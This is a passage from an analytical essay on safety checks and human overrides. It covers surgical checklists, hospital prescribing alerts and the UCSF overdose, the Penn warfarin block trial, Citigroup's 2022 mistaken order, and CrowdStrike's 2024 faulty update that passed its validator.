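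The fall in infections is harder to attribute to the checklist. Infections fell almost as far in operations where the team used no part of the list, even though fewer of those patients had antibiotics before the first cut. That group had only 10 infections, so the result may be due to chance, but infections may also have been falling for some other reason.

Full and partial use are also hard to compare because teams are more likely to finish the list when an operation goes to plan. If a patient deteriorates on the table, the team may rush them out before anyone thinks of the sign-out. Easier operations may therefore explain some of the apparent benefit of "full use". The nurses who carried out the checks also recorded them, and Møller's videos show that such records can differ greatly from what happened.

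### Items or conversation?

Some items can clearly prevent harm. Antibiotics work better when patients receive them before the surgeon cuts, and Haugen and colleagues found that those who got them by then had about half the odds of infection. They also credit the list's reminders to keep patients warm, since cold patients bleed more and get more infections.

However, these two items can explain only a small part of the Norwegian result. The share of patients who received antibiotics before the first cut rose from 54.5% to 63.1%. If antibiotics cut the risk of infection by 46%, as the study's odds ratio roughly implies, that rise would reduce infections by about 5%. The same calculation gives a reduction of about 7% for warm-air blankets, whose use rose from 35.3% to 42.4%. Infections fell by about half, so the rest of the fall must come from other items, better teamwork, a change in the patients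 or an unrelated improvement.

In the 2009 study, it is similarly unclear whether completing more steps explains the drop in complications. Haynes and colleagues tracked how often teams completed six concrete steps, including giving antibiotics, using a pulse oximeter and counting sponges. At one hospital in a rich country, teams completed all six for 94.1% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 94.2% afterward, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another hospital, the share rose from 3.6% to 55.3%, but complications fell only from 7.8% to 6.3%.

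None of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before the study, so the briefings were new even where the six steps were not. This suggests that the conversation may have helped, but a single hospital's complication rate can change a good deal by chance, and nobody measured how well its teams held the briefings. The Norwegian researchers did not measure briefings either. In a separate survey, they found no improvement in general safety culture, though staff said they could handle complex situations better when they used the checklist.

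Present evidence doesn't separate the effects of the checklist's items from those of the team's conversation. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery* (2026) reasonably credits both but doesn't establish how much each contributes. A trial could measure this by assigning some hospitals only the yes-or-no items, some only the introductions and briefings, and some the full list, with observers or video to confirm what teams did.

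Software could confirm the antibiotics and the sponge count more reliably than a tired nurse. But if the checklist helps mainly by getting people to talk, a hospital that automated the items and dropped the pause to talk would lose most of the benefit. In its guide to adapting the list, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality asks hospitals to make sure that someone still reads every item aloud and that everyone in the room has a chance to speak before the first cut.

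## Prescribing alerts in hospitals

In many hospitals, software checks prescriptions as doctors enter them on a computer. It compares the dose with the usual range for that drug, sometimes allowing for the patient's weight or kidney function, and looks for known allergies, duplicate orders and harmful interactions with the patient's other drugs. If it finds a problem, it shows an alert. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, an alert about an interaction describes the possible harm and often includes advice, such as monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug.

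Most alerts are soft blocks, which the doctor can dismiss with a click, sometimes after choosing a reason from a menu. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, also distinguishes interruptive alerts, which require a response, from passive ones, which appear on the screen but can be ignored. An interruptive alert may still let the doctor go ahead with the prescription.

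### How often doctors override alerts

In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override an average of 79.8% of drug interaction alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

An override isn't necessarily a mistake. The patient may have taken the same two drugs together for years without trouble, or the allergy in the record may be an error. To separate justified overrides from unjustified ones, researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to compare them with the patient's chart and with clinical guidelines. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, collected the results of 23 studies:

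| Type of alert | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides that were appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allergy | 46% to 95% | 63% to 100% |
| Interaction | 56% to 96% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 97% | 44% to 89% |

The range for interactions is too wide to reflect only how careful the doctors were. Each study used its own criteria for an appropriate override. Raters within a study usually agreed about the same overrides, so much of the variation probably comes from differences in the criteria and the alerts. Five years later, O'Sullivan and colleagues found the same problem, with inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to over 90%.

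A single large study is easier to interpret because it applies the same standards to every type of alert. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) summarises a study in which clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts over three years. Nearly all the overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of alerts about kidney function or the patient's age were not.

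Useless alerts make it harder to notice the useful ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that only 105 of 1,799 alerts (5.8%) were both correct and relevant to the patient. A doctor who dismissed them all unread would have been right about 94% of the time. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit that leads clinicians to overlook alerts that could prevent harm.

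The alerts also had limited coverage. Ward pharmacists in the same study made 244 interventions to improve patients' medication, and 158 came from their own review, not from an alert. These pharmacists were still looking for problems the software had missed, but fully reviewing each patient's drugs was part of their job, and a doctor with many other tasks may not look as hard.

Some systems accept an override only after the prescriber enters a reason. This resembles a waiver, but prescribers grant it to themselves and may not have thought about the reason. One doctor told EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, that they always enter "Benefit outweighs risk" to get past a recurring message. An auditor who counted completed reasons would conclude that someone had weighed the risk every time.

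The benefit of drug interaction alerts to patients is also uncertain. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts had a modest effect on what clinicians prescribed, but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The results were consistent with anything from a 44% fall to a 34% rise in the odds of such an interaction.

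*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports that dose-range alerts improved prescribing in six of seven studies and allergy alerts in all four, compared with five of ten for interaction alerts. However, most of the 69 studies in the review did not meet its quality criteria, and few measured what happened to patients.

### The warfarin trial

If doctors dismiss soft blocks, a hospital can make the block harder to dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial, published in 2010. The trial involved warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed.

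*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which began in August 2006 with nearly 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals. For a randomly chosen half, the software refused any order that would combine the two drugs. They could get round the block by phoning the pharmacy, or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, which they did only seven times. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because the way round it was deliberately inconvenient. The other half worked under the existing policy, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them about bleeding.

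The researchers counted an order as dropped if the clinician did not enter it again within 10 minutes.

| | Near-hard block | Pharmacist's call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders that triggered the block, or would have | 194 | 148 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Orders that clinicians dropped | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinicians, the odds of re-entering an order were 88% lower with the block. Its effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, although the two groups still differed at the end. The 10-minute limit may have favoured the block, because a pharmacist who phoned half an hour later could still have persuaded a doctor to change an order that had already been counted as a failure.

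The university's ethics board had first questioned whether it was ethical to leave half the clinicians without the block, because it seemed so certain to work. The board eventually approved the trial with monthly checks for harm, which found four patients whose treatment had gone wrong because of the block. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it when needed to prevent an infection. Two others received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. Strom and Schinnar report that none of the four patients' records showed an infection or clot that the delay could have caused, but the board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial after about six months.

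The block was very successful by its own measure, but that measure counted every dropped order as a good result, even if the patient urgently needed the drug. About one in 13 patients whose orders triggered the block had their treatment delayed or omitted. The researchers had not established how much bleeding the block prevented, so nobody could say whether the benefit justified these delays and omissions.

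The wording of the message may have contributed to the delays. It allowed an exception only if a patient urgently needed the antibiotic, and listed the pharmacy as the contact then. A doctor prescribing warfarin to a patient already on the antibiotic saw only an instruction to stop the antibiotic first. Two of the four delays involved warfarin.

The trial is good evidence that a near-hard block changes what doctors do. It is also a good example of human oversight, since people discovered the harm only by looking for something that the block's own measure left out. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* still lists the trial among the studies in which an alert improved prescribing, though it reports the delays separately.

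The hospitals went back to relying on phone calls from pharmacists. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 of their patients a year receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason. HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good* reports that Strom would use hard blocks very sparingly, for orders such as a pregnant woman's prescription for isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects.

### The 2013 overdose in San Francisco

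The same antibiotic, sold as Septra, nearly killed a 16-year-old boy at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), in 2013. Robert Wachter, the head of hospital medicine there, attended the hospital's review of the case. As he explains in The Hospitalist's *Bob Wachter's New Book Examines Healthcare in Digital Age*, the staff, the boy and his mother then agreed to let him write about it openly.

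Pablo Garcia, a boy with a rare genetic disease, was in hospital for a colonoscopy. He normally took one 160 mg tablet of Septra per dose. *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) recounts that a pharmacist asked the doctor to change her original order to 160 mg. The doctor typed 160 without realising that the software was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight. It multiplied the figure by Pablo's weight, about 38½ kg, and the order became 38½ tablets. Salber explains that the software had kept the unit from the original order, while EyeWorld attributes the error to a default setting for children under 40 kg, and both may be true.

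The software compared the dose with its limit and correctly warned the doctor of an overdose. She took the warning for another pointless alert and clicked past it. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019).

The hospital also required a pharmacist to approve every order before it reached a nurse. The pharmacist who reviewed this order received an overdose alert too, and dismissed it. The order had come back with the doctor's signature and the number he had asked for. The signature showed that a licensed doctor had submitted the order, but the pharmacist apparently took it to mean that she had corrected the dose. Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, reports Wachter's explanation that the staff saw the numbers they expected and didn't notice that the unit was wrong.

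Wachter reports in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that UCSF's doctors received about 30,000 of these alerts a month and its pharmacists about 160,000, so the doctor and the pharmacist were not necessarily careless.

A pharmacy robot then packed the tablets exactly as ordered, as it was designed to do. A person counting out 38½ tablets might have asked whether the order was right, as EyeWorld notes, but the robot had no test for that.

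The nurse, Brooke Levitt, was working on an unfamiliar ward and had previously given this antibiotic only as a liquid or through a drip. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided not to. She then scanned the bar code on a tablet, and the screen confirmed the quantity. The scan compared the packet with the order, so it could show only that the pharmacy had filled the order correctly. Levitt took the confirmation as a reason to go ahead, and wondered whether the boy might be in a research programme.

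Pablo's mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, and he swallowed them all. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

Only the two dose alerts tested whether the amount was dangerous, and the people who saw them had learned to expect false alarms. The robot and the bar-code scan checked whether the medication matched the order, which was already wrong, so more checks of that kind would not have helped. These two checks may have made things worse by making the order seem more credible at each step.

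Levitt's case is a very clear example for critics of automatic checks. She noticed the danger but set her doubt aside when a check passed, whereas the students who showed automation bias in Skitka's experiment mostly failed to look at their gauges. Levitt might have given the tablets even without a scanner, though, because the head nurse would have been just as busy.

Supporters can answer that the software detected the overdose twice and people overruled it both times. A hard block on doses more than ten times the usual dose would have stopped the order. Wachter does not want to go back to paper, and says in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) that patients are far safer with computers than without them. But he thinks a handwritten order would have avoided this error, because the doctor would have written the number of pills.

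### Fewer alerts, severity tiers and a way out

Wachter recommends that hospitals examine their alerts one at a time and remove those that people always dismiss, because each unnecessary alert makes the next one easier to ignore. This is sensible for many allergy and duplicate-drug alerts. But the override rate alone is a poor guide, because clinicians also dismiss many kidney alerts that they should heed. Hospitals should review a sample of the overrides before switching an alert off. AHRQ PSNet adds that software developers have been reluctant to remove alerts because they fear liability if a patient is then harmed.

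The best evidence for reducing alerts comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, which limited drug interaction alerts to combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* reports that staff then gave 12% fewer of these combinations per drug given. Staff also monitored patients better when they could not avoid a combination, and patients spent less time in intensive care, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024). Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so the result combines the effect of removing poor alerts in those units with that of introducing good ones in the other four.

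Doctors don't necessarily pay more attention to the alerts that remain after others are removed. In another study, removing interaction alerts of intermediate severity spared clinicians many interruptions, but the share of alerted orders in which they accepted the advice rose only from about 5.3% to 7.4%.

With tiered alerts, a hospital might block the most dangerous orders, interrupt the doctor for serious risks, and show minor ones in a corner of the screen. Seegert writes that the software at UCSF could not distinguish a serious error from a minor inaccuracy. If the tiers had been based on the size of the overdose, the alert for an order of 39 times the right dose would have looked very different from the alert for one slightly above the limit.

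AHRQ PSNet recommends sorting alerts into tiers by severity and suggests interrupting clinicians only for severe ones, but notes that experts have not agreed on the best approach. Some evidence supports making minor alerts passive, since all four studies of passive alerts in the review of 69 studies found better prescribing, though none was a randomised trial. Evidence about patient outcomes is scarcer, with only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessing clinical outcomes. Tiers also require someone to decide which dangers belong in each one, and clinicians will pay little attention to a danger placed too low.

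A hard block needs an exception for patients who really need the drug, and a named person who can approve it quickly. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Strom's trial showed what can happen when exceptions are inconvenient to get, but it did not compare ways of granting them. A hospital that copied the block could give the approver a time limit and send the request to a second person if the first did not answer.

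The approver also needs evidence from outside the order. UCSF's pharmacist had the authority to refuse the overdose, but he relied on a number he had supplied himself. If he had compared the 38½ tablets with the single tablet Pablo normally took, he would probably have seen the mistake. Wachter also wants all staff to be able to stop a treatment they doubt without being punished, which might have made it easier for Levitt to interrupt the head nurse.

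## Citigroup's mistaken 444 billion dollar order in 2022

Banks use hard and soft blocks to check share orders, much as hospitals use them to check prescriptions. On 2 May 2022, one mistaken order at Citigroup's London broker triggered both kinds on the same screen, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises firms' safety and soundness. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) follows the order almost minute by minute, while the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also describes four years of earlier warnings about the firm's controls.

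### The wrong field

That morning, a public holiday in Britain, Citigroup received a request to sell futures on a global share index. The trade would expose the firm to losses if shares fell, so a trader set out to offset part of the risk by selling 58 million dollars of European shares. A spreadsheet tool that could have helped build the order was unavailable, and the trader used the firm's order system directly.

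The system lets a trader set the size of a basket, a group of shares traded together, by entering either a dollar value or a number of index units in separate fields. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about 7,684 dollars, so the system created 349 orders in 13 countries with a total value of about 444 billion dollars.

The trader checked the order's size but looked at only one field, which normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index's last closing price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true total. A rule that an index price must be positive would have exposed the fault.

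### Through the controls

At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible. According to the PRA, 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without scrolling down.

The hard blocks still cancelled every order for more than 2 billion dollars or 200 million shares, 58 in all. A second window then showed the total value of the other 291 orders, about 196 billion dollars, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm them.

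The orders went to a trading algorithm, which splits each order into small pieces and sells them over the day. Its controls rejected seven orders because of missing data and closed markets. As it sold the others, four more automatic controls suspended 242 of them, for reasons such as a sharp move in a share's price.

| Control | Orders stopped | Value stopped (billion dollars) | Value left (billion dollars) |
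| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard blocks in the order system | 58 | 248 | 196 |
| Soft blocks in the order system | 0 | 0 | 196 |
| Final confirmation | 0 | 0 | 196 |
| Checks on entry to the algorithm | 7 | 7 | 189 |
| Suspensions during trading | 242 | 163 | about 25 |

The trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 14 minutes after the selling began. By then the algorithm had sold shares worth 1.4 billion dollars, and the firm lost 48 million dollars. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% within the first five minutes of selling. The FCA says the fall coincided with the sales, but does not say the sales caused it.

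The algorithm's slow pace probably prevented a much larger loss, since it had sold less than 1% of the 189 billion dollars it received when the trader cancelled the order. Amazon slowed down its server-removal tool after the S3 outage for the same reason.

### Hard and soft blocks on one screen

The soft blocks, which the trader could override, had much better limits than the hard ones. One warned of any single order above 50 million dollars, and another of any basket above 100 million. The basket warning would have appeared even if the mistake had been a thousand times smaller, but it stopped nothing. The hard limit of 2 billion dollars per order was about 12,000 times the average order in the basket the trader intended. The hard blocks still stopped more than half of the mistaken basket by value, because the trader could not override them.

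The comparison makes soft blocks look a little less effective than they can be, because the firm displayed them so badly. The only warning about the basket's total was at the bottom of the list, and it did not give the total because the missing price feed had affected it too. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". "Wave notional" was the firm's term for the value of a whole basket.

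The law firm Linklaters suggests in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* that the window may have trained traders to dismiss warnings, since one click cleared the whole list. An earlier incident supports this. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed the same kind of window and sent an order with price limits that should not have been there. The trader said the window appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Traders had learned that a warning usually did not signal a real problem, much like doctors who click past drug alerts.

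But the number of warnings cannot explain what happened at the final confirmation. That window showed the number of orders and their total value, which was about 3,400 times what the trader meant to sell. Perhaps the trader had stopped reading any windows, or saw no need to read this one because they had already checked the size. Neither regulator reports the trader's explanation.

### Where the limits came from

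Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York used the same order system with an additional hard block that cancelled any basket worth more than a set limit, which was 4 billion dollars in 2022. New York had used this block since May 2013, but the firm never extended it to London's version of the system.

Citigroup had another hard block in London, which cancelled any order larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume. It would have helped if it had applied to orders sent through the algorithm, but it covered only those sent straight to exchanges or outside brokers. The algorithm had its own controls, which may have made a second block look unnecessary, though neither regulator gives a reason for the gap.

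Neither regulator says who chose the limit of 2 billion dollars per order, or why. Three days after the incident the firm cut it to 250 million, and the PRA treats the size of that cut as evidence that the old limit was too high. This is weak evidence by itself, because organisations often tighten limits after an accident whether or not the old ones were reasonable. A stronger objection to the old limit is that a basket can contain hundreds of orders. Even the new limit could have let through as much as 73 billion dollars of the mistaken basket, if each of the 291 remaining orders had been just under 250 million.

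The algorithm included a control that suspended an order if the share's price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. The firm originally set this limit at 5%, but staff raised it to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic was causing large swings in share prices. This was sensible, because ordinary movements would otherwise have caused many false stops. But nobody reviewed the limit afterwards, and it was still 15% on 2 May 2022, when the control suspended only 8 orders, worth 2.4 billion dollars. The PRA thinks a 5% limit would have made the mistaken sales significantly smaller. It could not have prevented them altogether, because the control acts only after the price has moved, and the order itself may have caused that movement.

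A temporary change to a limit is easier to forget than a waiver. NASA's waivers for the shuttle's O-rings each covered one flight, so a manager had to grant another for the next. The 15% limit needed no renewal, and traders had little reason to complain about it because a looser limit causes fewer stops. The firm could have set the limit to return to 5% after, say, three months unless a named person extended the change. Managers can renew an exception out of habit, as NASA's did, but each renewal at least gives someone a chance to object.

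Citigroup required the owners of its mandatory trading controls to justify each limit once a year. The PRA reports that an outside reviewer found weaknesses in the 2021 exercise. The owners had overlooked an incorrectly recorded limit, and the risk staff could not always show that they had questioned the owners' reasons. The firm's inventory also left out two kinds of control in the order system, one based on average trading volume and the other on price. Elsewhere, traders changed the maximum size in a price-quoting system about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of these changes were increases.

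### The people watching

The team that normally watched the algorithm's orders for the firm's own traders was on scheduled leave. It was already short of staff, with one post vacant for a year. At 08:48, eight minutes before the mistaken order, it handed over to a desk that usually watched clients' orders.

Within six seconds of the order's arrival, the monitoring screen showed 284 alerts, one for each order, because every order exceeded 25 million dollars. The PRA notes that staff could see from the screen that the alerts all came from one desk and one trader. The covering desk did not report the alerts or the suspensions that followed. Its staff were answering clients who asked why the market was falling, and they phoned other trading desks and searched the news for a cause. They learned that their own firm was the cause only when a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled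 the order.

A second team watched for signs of disorderly markets across the whole firm. The team received eight of the 234 suspension alerts it should have received, because its software filtered out the rest. At 09:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, the team emailed the covering desk. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

The covering desk had the information but was busy with something else, while the second team never received most of it. Someone had presumably set up the filter to spare staff from unimportant alerts, which is reasonable. But a filter is also a check with a threshold, so it can miss important alerts, and in this case the miss was very costly.

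### Two readings of the same morning

Supporters of automatic checks can point out that automatic controls stopped or suspended about 418 billion of the 444 billion dollars. People stopped none of it before the selling began. The trader could have noticed the error in the value field, the list of warnings or the final confirmation, but missed it each time. The monitoring teams then had another 14 minutes to notice it.

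However, the trader finally stopped the order without being prompted by any block or alert. At 09:07 the trader opened a separate display of the desk's risk to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. It should have shown the desk gaining about 1.075 billion dollars of exposure to rising shares. Instead it showed 800 million in the opposite direction, and the figure was growing fast. The trader went back to the order system and found the mistake. Otherwise, the algorithm could have kept executing the 25 billion dollars of sell orders that no control had suspended. The monitoring staff also had authority to release the suspended orders.

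The risk display probably worked where the warnings had failed because the trader had a definite number in mind and compared it with a separate measurement. In the value field, the trader had compared 58 million with the same 58 million. The pharmacist in San Francisco had similarly approved an order because it showed the number he had asked for.

Critics can also argue that each layer of controls gave people a reason to rely on the next. This is plausible but hard to establish from a single order, because nobody can observe how people would have acted without the blocks. The trader misread the value before any warning appeared, so the warnings did not directly cause that mistake. But a trader who knows that more checks will follow may check less carefully.

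The evidence of displaced scrutiny is better for the people who managed the controls. In June 2018 the firm's internal auditors examined the part of the business where the incident later happened and blamed its weaknesses partly on "over reliance on partially mitigating controls". In August 2020 they reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks in this order system.

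### The missing invariant

Under New York's rule, no basket worth more than 4 billion dollars may leave the order system. The FCA concludes that this block would have cancelled every order in the mistaken basket, as would the 95% limit on average trading volume. Either of these missing rules could therefore have prevented the incident.

The first conclusion depends on how a hard block would have obtained the basket's value. The soft block on baskets could not calculate it that morning, and a hard block that relied on the same data might have had the same problem, although the correct total did appear in other fields of the system. Whichever data it uses, a hard block should refuse any order whose value it cannot calculate, because otherwise it stops working when the data are unreliable.

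Even a working hard limit of 4 billion dollars would miss some large errors. One extra zero on the intended order would have produced a basket of 580 million dollars, which the limit would allow, and it would stop the 5.8 billion dollar basket produced by two extra zeros. For orders between the soft limit of 100 million dollars and the hard limit, the firm still relies on the trader to read the warning.

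Such a limit would cost little even if it sometimes stopped a genuine basket. Suppose each false stop cost the firm 100,000 dollars in delay and each missed mistake cost 48 million dollars, the loss on 2 May. By the threshold formula, stopping baskets above the limit would be worthwhile if more than about one in 480 of them was a mistake. Including fines and other investors' losses would make the case stronger.

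### Could anyone have known?

Setting a limit was easier for Citigroup than it had been before the Challenger accident, when nobody had done the tests needed to set a sound temperature limit for the joint. Citigroup's New York staff had already chosen a limit and worked under it for nine years. Anyone who compared the two offices' lists of hard blocks would have seen the gap. The FCA evidently thought the firm should have known, because it based its fine on revenue earned since May 2013, when New York introduced the block.

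The PRA had written to the firms it regulates in August 2020 about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades, and asked them to assess themselves. Citigroup's broker replied in March 2021 that it had weaknesses on all 11 of the issues the PRA had raised, and listed 59 actions to correct them. But neither regulator reports that anyone asked for a limit on London's baskets before May 2022, and people can easily overlook a missing control when they review a list of existing ones.

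Citigroup tested the controls within each system but never followed a deliberately wrong order from one system to the next. It also did not test what would happen downstream if a trader overrode a soft block by mistake. A tester who entered a far too large basket in a test version and clicked through the warnings would have found that no control cancelled the whole basket.

Controls also need testing after they are in place. In January 2021 the firm switched off a check in its order-routing software that duplicated one elsewhere. A bug also disabled several other checks, including one against repeated orders. In May the software generated more than a million orders for one company's shares, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed before the firm did, because the check that would have alerted the firm's monitors was off.

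### Fines and later changes

The FCA fined the London broker £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA says the firm did not dispute its findings. The PRA's enforcement action was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. Germany's regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's Frankfurt company €12.975 million. Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024) reports that the company had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London but remained responsible for it.

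Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup had put in place a hard block in London on baskets above 4 billion dollars and the 95% limit on orders sent to the algorithm. It also returned the limit on price movements to 5%. An independent reviewer appointed under the PRA's powers thought these were positive steps toward preventing a similar incident, but found the testing inadequate. The PRA says the firm had corrected most of the problems raised by its auditors and compliance staff by May 2022, and planned to correct the rest before the end of 2025.

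The incident also led ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, to announce a review of how firms across the EU set and use pre-trade controls (ESMA, 2024). It found that most firms had these controls, but that their management of them varied and was "not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025).

In February 2026 ESMA (2026) issued non-binding guidance on how it interprets the existing rules. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm when they change a threshold. The full text, published by the Dutch regulator AFM, treats hard blocks as compulsory for firms that trade by algorithm. Traders should not be able to bypass a hard block by splitting an order or getting a colleague's consent, and any change to its limits should involve risk and compliance staff. The guidance strongly recommends soft blocks,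 and repeated ones should alert the people monitoring trades.

ESMA also recommends that traders do something more active than clicking to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order details. The effectiveness of this step would depend heavily on which details the trader had to enter. If the system had asked Citigroup's trader to retype the quantity, the trader would probably have typed 58 million again, and the two entries would have matched. If it had asked for the total value in dollars, the trader would have entered 58 million, which would not have matched the calculated value of 444 billion.

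The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, but some had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how the controls worked.

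## The CrowdStrike update that passed its validator in 2024

On 19 July 2024, an automatic check at the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike passed an update that then crashed millions of computers. Unlike Citigroup's trader, who overrode correct warnings, CrowdStrike's staff had no warning to override. The company explained why the check passed the update in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), published five days later, and more fully in its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), published in August.

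### Twenty-one inputs and twenty values

CrowdStrike's main product is a program called a sensor, which runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. Between new versions of the sensor, the company sends out small files of patterns for it to look for. CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* reports 10 to 12 of these updates a day. A program called the Content Validator checks each one before release.

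In February 2024 a new version of the sensor added a type of pattern for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The failure then developed in steps:

- A definition file said that patterns of this type had 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
- The validator compared new patterns with the definition file and not with the code, so it accepted patterns that used input 21.
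- The patterns released in March and April had a wildcard in field 21, meaning that any value would do. The sensor never needed the missing input, and everything worked.
- On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns. One of them required a particular value in field 21, and the validator passed it.
- Sensors tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, and reached a part of memory that held no valid data. This part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole computer.

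CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the computers that had already crashed still had to be repaired, at first by hand. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. At a congressional hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), members described grounded flights, cancelled operations and failed emergency calls, and cited an insurer's estimate of 5.4 billion dollars in losses.

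The first report blamed "a bug in the Content Validator", which is a little misleading. According to the second report, the validator's job was to check patterns against the definition file, and the faulty pattern did match that file. CrowdStrike later corrected the code to supply 21 inputs, so the definition apparently described what the designers had intended. The validator could not detect that the code supplied fewer inputs than the definition specified.

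### Why the update got so little testing

CrowdStrike gave three reasons for releasing the July patterns: a test of the new pattern type in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the success of the earlier patterns. None of these could have revealed the fault, because the March test and the earlier patterns used a wildcard in field 21, and the validator relied on the definition file.

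New versions of the sensor went through a much fuller process:

| | New versions of the sensor | Pattern updates before the outage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Automated and manual tests of every version | The validator for every update, and a stress test only for each new type of pattern |
| Release | CrowdStrike's own computers first, then early adopters, then everyone | No stages |
| Customers' choice | The latest version or either of the two before it | No comparable choice |

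The company's statement about trust is good evidence that the validator displaced scrutiny, because the company gave the check as a reason for going ahead. It does not show that people used to examine each update and stopped when the validator arrived. CrowdStrike also wanted speed, since attackers keep changing their methods, and it regarded the updates as data, which may have seemed less dangerous than code. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, Meyers (2024) told Congress on the company's behalf that its validation and testing processes had been in use for a decade. Over that time, CrowdStrike seems to have let the validator replace a whole stage of testing.

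CrowdStrike could have learned from a competitor's experience. Eric Swalwell, a member of the congressional subcommittee, said in his written statement that the security firm Symantec had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007 and had then begun releasing updates in stages. Citigroup's London office had similarly lacked a limit that its New York office had used for years.

The fuller process was not enough either. The missing input was a fault in the sensor's own code, which had passed all the tests in the middle column and been released in stages. CrowdStrike had chosen 12 automated test cases to represent normal use, and all of them had a wildcard in field 21. A staged release reveals only faults that have an effect during the release, and this one had no effect until July.

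### What a passed check proves

The validator confirmed that the update matched its specification, the definition file, but did not check whether that specification matched the sensors on customers' computers. Computer scientists argued about this gap in the 1970s and 1980s, when they debated mathematical proofs that a program is correct. Such proofs are far more demanding than CrowdStrike's validator, but they also compare a program with a specification.

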